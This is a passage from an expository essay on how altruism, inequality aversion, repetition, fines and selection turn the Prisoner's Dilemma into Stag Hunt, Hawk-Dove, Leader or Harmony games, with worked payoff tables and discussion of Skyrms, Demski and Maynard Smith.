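
The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built a general theory around the two matrices in 1978. In *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, Borden (1983) explains that the given matrix reflects people's own needs and skills and their circumstances. People notice how their actions would affect each other and re-evaluate the outcomes accordingly. This produces the effective matrix, which guides their behaviour.

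Kelley and Thibaut describe several rules for re-evaluating outcomes. A player may try to maximise the pair's joint gain, the other's gain, or the difference between his own gain and the other's. Griffin, in *Social Exchange Theory of John Thibaut & Harold Kelley*, uses the case of Perry Smith and Dick Hickock, who murdered a Kansas family in 1959. Police questioned them separately. Griffin gives going free a value of 9, a short jail term 6, a life sentence 3 and hanging 0. Applying each rule to these numbers gives the following effective payoffs, with silence as cooperation:

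| What each man maximises | T | R | P | S | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own result | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | confess |
| Joint gain | 9 | 12 | 6 | 9 | stay silent |
| The other's gain | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | stay silent |
| Relative gain | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | confess |

Two men who maximised joint gain would be playing the Harmony game, whereas two who maximised relative gain would both confess. The second pair would no longer regret confessing, because mutual silence would also leave them level. Griffin cites Truman Capote's report that Hickock, who was later hanged along with his accomplice, was thinking competitively when he confessed.

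Caring only about the other person always leads to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, notes that two players can both lose by favouring each other. This happens in Deadlock, where each player helps the other by cooperating, but both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Real changes of heart need not follow any of these rules. Borden imagines a couple whose flat needs cleaning. Each of them rates the four possible outcomes, first by self-interest and then with the other in mind:

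| | Both clean | He cleans alone | She cleans alone | Neither cleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His given rating | 3 | −6 | 8 | −1 |
| His effective rating | 8 | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Her given rating | 5 | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Her effective rating | 8 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

His given ratings are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so he does better by not cleaning, whatever she does. She prefers to clean whatever he does, so she ends up cleaning alone. His effective ratings are those of a Stag Hunt, so he wants to clean if she does. Since she will clean in any case, he can safely join in. Her ratings also change, but they are those of Harmony both before and after.

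No single weight on her ratings would turn his first row into his second. He adds 5 points to cleaning together, partly because he likes doing things with her. He also takes 2 points off leaving her to clean alone, although she rates that outcome above zero. If people can adjust each cell separately, the theory can fit almost any choice. Griffin asks whether such transformations are testable refinements or just attempts to save a failing hypothesis. Borden tried to measure them by asking 17 married and 15 cohabiting couples how they felt about activities with and without their partners. Borden found strong evidence that transformations matter, despite some uncertainty about the measurements. To predict which game will result, a theorist needs a rule with fewer adjustable values.

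### How much concern it takes

The simplest such rule adds a fixed fraction of the other player's payoff to one's own. Let each player give the other's payoff a weight of a, where a weight of 1 means caring about both equally. The given payoffs must be on a common scale, as money or years in prison are. The effective payoffs are then:

- for mutual cooperation, R + aR
- for defecting alone, T + aS
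- for cooperating alone, S + aT
- for mutual defection, P + aP

Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when R + aR is at least T + aS. Rearranging gives

a ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is what this costs the other player. Cooperating with a defector becomes the better reply when S + aT is at least P + aP, or

a ≥ (P − S) / (T − P).

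Here the numerator is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector, and the denominator is what the defector gains from it. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) derives equivalent thresholds for players who divide a total weight of 1 between their own payoff and the other player's.

The same degree of concern can lead to three different games. In each row of this table, the given payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player cares half as much about the other's payoff as about his own:

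| Given T, R, P, S | Effective T, R, P, S | Effective game | Weight for stable mutual cooperation | Weight for cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 4, 4.5, 3, 2 | Stag Hunt | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Hawk-Dove | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 10, 3, 1, 0 | 10, 4.5, 1.5, 5 | Leader | 7/3 | 1/9 |

In all three dilemmas, S starts at 0 and R rises from 3 to 4.5. They differ in how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and against a defector. With 4, 3, 2, 0, defecting gains a player 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. Concern therefore overcomes the temptation to exploit a cooperator before it overcomes the temptation to defect against a defector, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. With 5, 3, 1, 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Half-weight concern is enough to make a player cooperate with a defector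 but not enough to stop him exploiting a cooperator, so the game becomes Hawk-Dove.

In general, growing concern leads to a Stag Hunt if T − R is smaller than P − S, and to Hawk-Dove if it is larger. If they are equal, the two thresholds coincide and the Prisoner's Dilemma turns directly into Harmony. The familiar payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1 have this property, with both thresholds at one half, so an example that uses them will never show concern producing a Stag Hunt.

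Leader requires a further reversal, because S has to pass R. This happens when S + aT exceeds R + aR, or

a > (R − S) / (T − R).

This threshold is the reciprocal of the first. It is below 1 only if R − S is smaller than T − R, that is, if T + S > 2R. So Leader can arise among people who care less about each other than about themselves only if taking turns at defecting would beat mutual cooperation. In the third dilemma, T + S is 10 and 2R is 6. The game becomes Hawk-Dove when the weight passes 1/9 and Leader when it passes 3/7. Above a weight of 1, each player would prefer the other to get the higher payoff, and the game is Hero.

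Because the two thresholds are reciprocals, a weight below 1 can make mutual cooperation stable in some dilemmas and produce Leader in others, but it can't do both in the same dilemma. The players in Leader care enough about each other to see that one of them defecting alone is better for the pair, but they still have to decide which of them will defect.

That result depends on adding up payoffs. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use the logarithm of each payoff instead, so that a player who cares about the other minds most when the other is left with very little. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium at a weight of

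(log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

This is at most 1 when TS ≤ R². Xu and colleagues require this separately, but it already follows from their definition of a social dilemma, which includes 2R > T + S. The formula is more informative outside that definition, as in the third dilemma. Logarithms require positive payoffs, so we add 1 to each, which gives 11, 4, 2, 1. The threshold is then about 0.73, compared with 7/3 under the simple sum. People who care in this way could settle on mutual cooperation in a game that would be Leader for people who add up payoffs.

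The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that its answer depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 to each payoff instead of 1 raises the threshold to about 2.2, although the differences between outcomes don't change. The rule therefore makes sense only if a payoff of zero means something, such as having nothing to live on.

### When only one player cares

The thresholds also show how concern for others can leave a player open to exploitation. In De Luca's example, the prisoners get 1 year each if both cooperate and 5 years each if both defect. If only one defects, he goes free and the other gets 6 years. Suppose the first prisoner gives both sentences equal weight while the second counts only his own. The first will cooperate whatever the second does, but the second will defect, so the first serves 6 years.

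For Nora and Luis, whose possible sentences were 0, 1, 5 and 10 years, the danger is smaller. Mutual silence becomes an equilibrium when each gives a year of the other's sentence at least one-ninth the weight of a year of their own. But neither would stay silent against someone sure to confess unless they cared about the other at least as much as themselves. If Nora gives Luis's years half weight and knows he doesn't care about hers, she confesses too. The long sentence for the lone cooperator makes P − S large, so there is a wide range of concern in which she stays silent if Luis does and confesses if he confesses.

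### Disliking inequality

Concern for others can also be a dislike of unequal results. In a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, players lose utility when they have less than the other player and also when they have more. We can call the first loss envy and the second guilt. The weight on envy is at least as large as the weight on guilt, which is below 1.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection give both players the same payoff in a symmetric game, so R and P stay as they were. Guilt lowers T by the guilt weight times T − S, and envy lowers S by the envy weight times T − S. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the guilt weight reaches

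(T − R) / (T − S).

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the dilemma that half-weight altruism turned into Hawk-Dove becomes a Stag Hunt once the weight on guilt exceeds 2/5. It can't become Hawk-Dove or Leader, because both require S to exceed P, and envy only lowers S.

Cooperating in the resulting Stag Hunt is risky. Suppose envy and guilt both have a weight of one half. T falls from 5 to 2.5 and S from 0 to −2.5, while R stays at 3 and P at 1. A player should then cooperate only if he thinks the other will cooperate with probability above 7/8. As long as envy weighs at least as much as guilt, defection is risk-dominant in every Stag Hunt that this model produces from a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. This is because the gap between T and S was already larger than the gap between R and P, and it does not shrink.

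Altruism can support cooperation better than inequality aversion does. In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, altruism makes cooperation risk-dominant once the weight on the other player's payoff passes 3/5. So two people who dislike inequality and two people who wish each other well may both be in a Stag Hunt, but the first pair usually needs much more trust to cooperate.

### Choosing what to want

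Macintosh asks whether a rational person facing a Prisoner's Dilemma could decide to acquire more cooperative preferences. Suppose Ann, who is self-interested, considers adopting Sen's other-regarding ranking. Judged by her current preferences, the change would be a mistake whatever Ben does. If he stays self-interested, he will exploit her, and if he changes too, she would have done better to stay self-interested and exploit him.

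The Assurance ranking protects her from known defectors, but it has the problem with hidden moves described earlier. It also makes her cooperate with unconditional cooperators, whom she would rather exploit given her present preferences.

Ann also can't safely keep her old ranking and act as if she had a better one. Once Ben has committed to cooperating, she does better by her old ranking if she drops the act. Ben can foresee this, so he won't cooperate. Macintosh makes the same objection to Gauthier's disposition to cooperate with like-minded people. A disposition that Ann couldn't drop would solve the problem, but it would force her to cooperate without making cooperation rational.

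Macintosh argues that Ann should replace her preferences with new ones: to cooperate with people who have the same conditional preferences, and to defect against everyone else, including unconditional cooperators. Her new preferences give people like her a reason to cooperate with her, which serves her original preferences. When she then cooperates, she is doing what she now most wants to do. In Macintosh's view, it is rational to keep one's preferences only if adopting others would not satisfy them better.

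This argument does not change the orthodox verdict on the Prisoner's Dilemma, since Ann's payoffs have changed by the time she cooperates. It concerns her earlier choice between sets of preferences, which affects what Ben will do. Macintosh admits that it is unclear whether people have direct control over their wants, and that if Ann has given up her old preferences, it is hard to say whom their fulfilment now satisfies.

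Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado, in *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, turn the idea into a formal test. They give each player a "mental state", a set of effective payoffs. An outcome is a mental equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium for players with those mental states and neither player could get a higher given payoff by having a different mental state. On the question of control, they suggest that emotions respond to incentives. For example, a traveller whose flight has been cancelled may become truly angry on learning that an acquaintance got a seat by being assertive.

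In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both mental equilibria. Leaving aside players who are indifferent between outcomes, mutual cooperation is a mental equilibrium only if both players prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so both must have effective payoffs like those in a Stag Hunt. Harmony payoffs don't sustain mutual cooperation, because a player who cooperates unconditionally gives the other a reason to become selfish.

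Winter and colleagues conclude that altruism cannot drive cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this does not hold for all payoffs. In their example the payoffs are 5, 4, 1, 0, and defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does. The altruism thresholds for cooperating with a cooperator and with a defector are therefore both one quarter, so anyone altruistic enough to do the first will also do the second. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2, 0, players who give the other's payoff half the weight of their own have the effective payoffs of a Stag Hunt, and their altruism passes the test. Altruism can sustain cooperation in this sense whenever T − R is less than P − S.

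Their case against inequality aversion is similarly limited. It relies on an asymmetric game in which mutual cooperation gives one player 40 and the other 60. If the first player alone defects, both get 45, so he earns more and the payoffs become equal. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, strong enough guilt does meet their condition.

Such preferences could evolve. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, individuals inherit a weight on the other player's payoff and play the equilibrium of the game with payoffs weighted this way, but the original payoffs determine how many offspring they have. With T set at 5, selfish players would defect for any R below 5, yet cooperation evolved once R exceeded 4. Individuals with more concern for others cooperated more and received more cooperation. A high R favours this because it lowers T − R, which allows for individuals who cooperate with caring partners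 and defect against selfish ones.

All these arguments depend on people being able to tell what others really want. Salahshour and Couzin give their players perfect information about each other's altruism. Winter and colleagues say that an emotion has to be genuine to work as a commitment, and that if players can't observe each other's mental states at all, only the ordinary Nash equilibria remain. If pretence went undetected, a player who only pretended to have changed would do best of all, by defecting while others cooperated.

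However, Winter and colleagues show that imperfect detection, based on noisy signals, can be enough. For a rough idea of how accurate it must be, suppose conditional cooperators always recognise one another and detect a pretender with probability q. A pretender gets P when detected and T otherwise, while a sincere cooperator gets R. Pretenders therefore do worse on average than sincere cooperators when q exceeds (T − R) / (T − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, cooperators need to catch more than half of the pretenders. With 10, 3, 1, 0, they need to catch more than seven in nine.

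## The view that repetition and enforcement make it a Stag Hunt

Two prisoners who don't care about each other may still keep quiet if they expect to work together again, or if their gang punishes informers. From such cases, some writers conclude that the Stag Hunt is a better model of social cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) argues that the game should be a focal point for social contract theory, which explains social rules by the benefits people get from agreeing to them.

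Skyrms argues that a social contract makes sense only if life without it is an equilibrium, because otherwise people could easily leave that condition. Life under the contract must also be an equilibrium, or it would not last. A Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it can't represent both conditions, but a Stag Hunt can. Skyrms finds Stag Hunts in David Hume's writings, such as two men rowing a boat that moves only if both row, and two neighbours draining a shared meadow. Hume thought a thousand people could never drain the meadow together. If the job needs all of them, and each of the other 999 is 99.9 percent likely to turn up, the chance that they all do is about 37 percent.

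Skyrms also thinks that some apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes's "Foole" holds that it can be reasonable to break a covenant. Hobbes replies that nobody will knowingly accept a covenant-breaker into their society. On Skyrms's reading, the Foole specifies the wrong game because he leaves out the future.

Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* extends this to most apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas. These are usually repeated, seen by people who will remember, or played by people who can make enforceable contracts. Sometimes the players also know a lot about how the others think (at the extreme, they are programs that can read each other's code). Any of these features can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but a player who expects everyone else to defect still does best to defect.

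### Adding up the rounds

To see how repetition does this, suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after each round there is a probability d of another. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − d), so d = 0.8 gives five. The players have only two strategies, Tit for Tat and defecting every time. Tit for Tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

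Two Tit for Tat players each get 3 a round, or an average of 15 in total, and two constant defectors each get 1 a round, or an average of 5. When a constant defector plays Tit for Tat, the defector gets 5 in the first round and the Tit for Tat player gets 0. Both then defect for an average of four more rounds, getting 1 each time, so the defector averages 9 in total and the Tit for Tat player averages 4.

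| d = 0.8 | Tit for Tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **Always defect** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt. In general, the totals are R/(1 − d) for mutual Tit for Tat, T + dP/(1 − d) for defecting against it, P/(1 − d) for mutual defection, and S + dP/(1 − d) for playing Tit for Tat against a defector. Mutual Tit for Tat is an equilibrium when the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

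d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 0.5. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large d is, because a Tit for Tat player who meets a defector loses P − S in the first round and never gets it back. But that loss is only 1 whatever the length of the game, while the gains from cooperating grow as the game gets longer.

Tit for Tat becomes risk-dominant when the totals in its row add up to more than those in the other row. This requires

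d > 1 − (R − P) / (T − S),

which is 0.6 here. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the repeated game is a Stag Hunt, but defection is risk-dominant.

| d | Both Tit for Tat | Defector against Tit for Tat | Both defect | Tit for Tat against defector | Chance of meeting Tit for Tat needed to play it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | never worth it |
| 0.55 | 6.67 | 6.22 | 2.22 | 1.22 | 69% |
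| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 6% |

Skyrms does the same calculation with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6. His cooperators play "Trigger": they cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Each player totals 7.5 if both play Trigger and 5 if both always defect. When the two strategies meet, the defector gets 7 and the Trigger player gets 4. So his example is also a Stag Hunt in which defection is risk-dominant, since 7 + 5 is more than 7.5 + 4.

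In a single round, defecting still brings 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But the players now choose plans for a whole series of rounds, so their set of strategies is different. A commenter on Demski's post objected that repetition and enforcement can be added to either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, whereas the games themselves differ in their payoffs. Demski replied that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a different game from a single one, with many more strategies and different equilibria. Binmore could agree with that without changing his verdict on the single round.

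A table with only two strategies can also make cooperation look safer than it is. Suppose a player facing Tit for Tat alternates between defecting and cooperating. Each time he defects he gains 2 (T − R), but he loses 3 (R − S) in the next round, when he cooperates and the opponent retaliates. Alternating is profitable if d is below 2/3. So once alternation is allowed, mutual Tit for Tat is an equilibrium only when d is at least 2/3, rather than 0.5. Trigger doesn't have this weakness, but under it a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

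Reputation can replace repetition among strangers. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) considers cooperators who defect only against people they know to be defectors, much like the conditional cooperators who had to detect pretenders. If they know someone's reputation with probability 0.8, the four payoffs are 3, 1.8, 1 and 0.8. These are the totals in the first table divided by five, so an 80 percent chance of being recognised as a defector has the same effect as an 80 percent chance of meeting again.

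### Leaving the hare equilibrium

Skyrms thinks repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma's problem of cooperation into the Stag Hunt's, without solving it. A group that hunts hare still needs some way to start hunting stag. If strategies spread when they earn more than average, a few stag hunters in a population of hare hunters will die out. Chance experiments may eventually tip the whole group into hunting stag, but they can also tip it back. When such experiments are rare, the group spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is hunting hare in Skyrms's example, where a stag is worth 4 and a hare 3.

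This makes the second threshold above, d = 0.6, more important than the first. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but rare mistakes and experiments favour defection in the long run.

Skyrms cites work by Glenn Ellison in which players arranged in a circle, dealing only with their neighbours, also end up hunting hare most of the time, and get there much faster. Letting players choose their partners does more to help cooperation. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, individuals return more often to partners with whom they have done well, and stag hunters learn to find each other and prosper. If players occasionally imitate whoever is doing best, and change partners faster than they change strategies, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag. But if they choose the best reply to the last strategy they met, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who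 never interact with each other.

### Fines and rewards

Unlike repetition, a fine or a reward changes the payoffs of a single round. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) describes six routes by which such changes turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove or Harmony. The order in which the payoffs change can matter as much as which game results.

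Suppose everyone in a large population defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an authority introduces a fine of 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, but nobody has a reason to start cooperating, because cooperating is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the others cooperate.

Now suppose the authority starts by paying 1.5 to anyone who cooperates with a defector. S rises above P, the game becomes Hawk-Dove, and some people begin to cooperate. Adding the fine turns it into Harmony, and everyone comes to cooperate. The authority can then stop the payments, which nobody is collecting any more. This leaves the same Stag Hunt as before, but the population is now in the cooperative equilibrium. Helbing and Lozano suggest that taxes that vary over time could produce this sequence.

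Cooperation is riskier if the cooperators must punish defectors themselves. With the same fine of 2.5 and a loss of 1 to the punisher, S falls to −1, and cooperating gives the higher payoff only if more than four-fifths of the others cooperate. Punishment of this kind can produce a Stag Hunt but never Harmony, because it lowers a cooperator's payoff against a defector. It also adds a third option, cooperating but leaving the punishment to others.

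Helbing and Lozano themselves propose group pressure that is strongest when everyone defects and disappears when everyone cooperates. If the fine for defecting on a cooperator is 6 times the share of defectors in the population, cooperation settles at one half when it starts above one third, and otherwise dies out. Raising the maximum fine from 6 to 20 brings the final share of cooperators to about 89 percent from any start above 6 percent. The share never reaches 100 percent because the last few defectors face almost no fine.

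The way a reward is paid can affect which game it produces. A bonus of the same size for every cooperator raises R and S equally. *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) studies a fixed prize split among all cooperators. With two players, a prize of ρ raises R by only ρ/2 but S by the full ρ, since a lone cooperator keeps all of it. If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game becomes Hawk-Dove when the prize exceeds 1, and Harmony when it exceeds 4. Increasing the shared prize leads to a Stag Hunt only if P − S is more than twice T − R, while with a bonus for each cooperator, P − S need only exceed T − R.

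A shared prize also has to be large to get everyone to cooperate in a larger group. Suppose ten players each play this Prisoner's Dilemma with the other nine, making one choice for all nine games. A prize above 9 is enough to make someone cooperate when nobody else does. For everyone to keep cooperating, the prize has to be at least 180, because each player then receives only a tenth of it and could gain 18 by defecting, 2 from each of the other nine.

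### Selection that acts like a changed matrix

In biology, a Prisoner's Dilemma can work like a different game even when the payoffs of each encounter stay the same. Taylor and Nowak examine five mechanisms that can favour cooperation: repeated meetings, reputation, kinship, competition between groups, and networks where individuals interact only with their neighbours. For each mechanism, they derive a new payoff matrix. Cooperation and defection spread roughly as they would if individuals met at random and played the game with those payoffs.

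Repetition and reputation can produce a Stag Hunt from any Prisoner's Dilemma. The other three mechanisms, like growing concern for others, can produce a Stag Hunt only if T − R is smaller than P − S, and Hawk-Dove only if it is larger. Taylor and Nowak reverse this rule in their conclusion, but their derivations give it correctly. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, siblings therefore play Hawk-Dove, as the half-weight altruists do, because each counts half of the other's payoff.

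Group competition has a similar effect. In Taylor and Nowak's model, groups whose members earn more split more often and replace other groups. With 40 groups of 60, the effective payoffs are T = 3.4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 1.2, which is again Hawk-Dove. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. If each individual has three neighbours, T falls by 0.75 and S rises by 0.75, which doesn't change the order of the payoffs, and having more neighbours makes these changes smaller.

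These matrices describe how behaviour spreads, and an individual who defects on a cooperator still gets 5. But the payoffs of an encounter can also evolve. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models two predators that each either stalk or chase their prey. Their body size affects what they can catch, how much they can eat, and how much they leave for an unsuccessful partner. As body size evolves, the payoffs change, and the population can pass from a Prisoner's Dilemma through Hawk-Dove to Harmony. Király and colleagues call their model a toy and use it to show that such a path is possible, without claiming that lions followed it.

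### When players know the last round

The argument from repetition depends on players not knowing when the game will end. If both know that it will last exactly ten rounds, but can choose only Tit for Tat or constant defection, the game still looks like a Stag Hunt. Two Tit for Tat players get 30 each, and two defectors get 10 each. When a defector plays against Tit for Tat, the defector gets 14 and the Tit for Tat player gets 9.

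But a player who plays Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 against a player who uses Tit for Tat throughout. If both plan to defect in the tenth, each does better by defecting from the ninth, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning is called backward induction. The two-strategy table doesn't show this because it leaves out every plan that defects only near the end.

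A version of this argument applies even if the players know only that the game can't go on past some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who know they will never do business more than a trillion times. If they reached the trillionth sale, they would both cheat, so they would also cheat at the one before, and so on back to today. The argument requires each to expect the other to keep reasoning this way even after a trillion honest sales, which is hard to believe. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

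A reviewer of Demski's post, writing as AllAmericanBreakfast, similarly objected that because people die, all their games have a maximum length, so rational players should always defect. The reviewer suggested that Demski's argument might hold only for institutions that could last indefinitely, or for players who assume that everyone rational will make the same choice. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown. Even in a very long game of known length, she said, cooperation is nearly an equilibrium, because nobody can gain more than a tiny fraction of the total by deviating. The reviewer accepted the correction.

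Kosoy's second point answers the objection about death better than her first. The first assumes the game could always go on for another round, and a human life can't. But in a game of a thousand rounds, defecting in the last one adds 2 to a total of 3,000, and someone even slightly careless about small gains may not bother to defect.

### Which equilibrium?

Repetition may also create more equilibria with cooperation than the players want. According to the folk theorem, if a game is likely enough to continue, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is P per round.

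Demski's example has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Alice cooperates two-thirds of the time and demands that Bob always cooperate, threatening to defect forever if he ever fails to. She averages 2⅓ a round and he averages 1⅓. The deal is unfair, but Bob accepts it because mutual defection would give him only 1. He could make the opposite demand of her with an equally good threat. If both make their demands at once, both carry out their threats and defect from then on.

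One commenter observed that players have more room to make such demands when cooperation is worth more. If mutual defection is worth 1 and mutual cooperation is worth 1.1, hardly any unequal deal would be acceptable to both players. If mutual cooperation is worth 999, they would both accept nearly any unequal deal.

Demski concludes that most apparent Stag Hunts contain several stags, with different hunters preferring different ones, and models the choice between them as the "Schelling Pub" game. (The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking.) In the game, Alice and Bob want to meet at a pub. Alice likes the Xavier twice as much as the Yggdrasil, and Bob's preference is the reverse. Both value either pub ten times as much if they are there together.

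| | Bob: Xavier | Bob: Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice: Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

To compare this with the other games, relabel the moves by whose favourite each player chooses. If we call going to one's own favourite pub "cooperating", the table becomes:

| | Bob: own favourite | Bob: Alice's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: own favourite** | 2, 2 | 20, 10 |
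| **Alice: Bob's favourite** | 10, 20 | 1, 1 |

S is 20, T is 10, R is 2 and P is 1, and this order defines Hero. The hero is the friend who gives up a favourite pub. The game is Hero rather than Leader because two friends who both insist on their favourites do slightly better than two who both give way. If both insisting led to a quarrel that was worse than both giving way, the game would be Leader, with giving way as cooperation.

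Demski says that all the Nash equilibria of this game are Pareto efficient, but only the two pure ones are. In the mixed equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite pub with probability 19/27 and expects about 7.3, less than either would get by meeting at their less preferred pub.

Another reviewer tested Demski's claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer judged that climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War arms race fit the pub game well. Advertising by rival firms did not, partly because the law restricts what they may agree to. An athlete deciding whether to take drugs faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with an authority that punishes defection, but the officials negotiating the rules face something like the pub game. The reviewer counted this as a success for Demski, bringing the total to four out of five. That count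 is generous, because the athletes and the officials are playing different games and the reviewer did not work out the payoffs in any example.

The reviewer also pointed out that people can often turn a single decision into a series of smaller ones. Two countries that don't trust each other enough to disarm all at once can each scrap a few weapons, check that the other has done the same, and continue.

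The pub game is an imperfect model of bargaining in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because it makes mutual concession the worst outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob can each either insist on the favourable deal described above or concede it to the other. If both concede, both cooperate all the time. As Demski notes, neither has a motive to punish the other for cooperating more than a deal requires, so they get 2 each. Their average payoffs per round in the long run are then:

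| | Bob concedes | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice concedes** | 2, 2 | 1⅓, 2⅓ |
| **Alice insists** | 2⅓, 1⅓ | 1, 1 |

This is Hawk-Dove. Repetition lets Alice and Bob sustain full cooperation, but each would still rather insist if the other is going to concede.

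## The view that the conflict is Hawk-Dove or Leader

Biologists who study animal fights and political scientists who study international crises often deal with conflicts in which mutual defection is the worst result for both sides. If two nuclear powers both refuse to back down and go to war, each would have done better to give in. Bertrand Russell compared Cold War brinkmanship to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other.

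In Hawk-Dove and Leader, a player who expects the other to defect does best to cooperate, which usually means giving way. Someone has to give way, and each player wants it to be the other.

### A fight over a prize

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight as dangerously as they could. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer won't attack a rival that turns and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain such restraint as good for the species, but natural selection acts mainly on individuals. So Maynard Smith and Price looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly the whole population has adopted it.

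They relied on computer simulations. The simple matrix that biologists now use appears in a later paper by Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Two animals compete for a prize worth V, and an animal that is seriously injured loses C. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "dove" only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Two doves have equal chances of winning, so each expects V/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, so each expects (V − C)/2.

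If playing dove counts as cooperation, then T = V, R = V/2, P = (V − C)/2 and S = 0. T is always greater than R, which is always greater than both P and S. Only the order of P and S depends on C, the cost of injury. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if V is greater than C, which makes P positive, and Hawk-Dove if C is greater than V, which makes P negative.

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V and a dove's is (1 − h)V/2. The two are equal at equilibrium, where h = V/C. Below that share, hawks do better than doves and spread, and above it, doves do better. Some cooperation therefore always survives in Hawk-Dove, but hawks can always invade a population of doves.

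| Prize V | Injury cost C | T | R | P | S | Game | Share of hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | all | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Hawk-Dove | half | 1 |

Raising the cost of injury, C, from 2 to 8 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Hawk-Dove and halves the number of hawks, but the animals are no better off. They fight in only a quarter of their contests, but each injury is four times as severe. When C is between 2 and 8, they are worse off than at either end, and at 4 the injuries cancel out the whole value of the prize. Above 8, they are better off than they were at 2, because enough fights are deterred to outweigh the greater harm from each injury. When C is 16, only a quarter are hawks and the average payoff is 1.5.

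The matrix leaves out how an animal responds to its opponent during the fight. Maynard Smith and Price included a "Retaliator", which displays at first but answers a dangerous attack with one of its own. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy in the simulation did better, and only a strategy that never fights did as well. Restraint can thus be much more stable than in the two-strategy game, for the same reason that Tit for Tat supports cooperation. But Maynard Smith and Parker report a later finding by Gale and Eaves that a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which attack but retreat if the other fights back, can also be stable.

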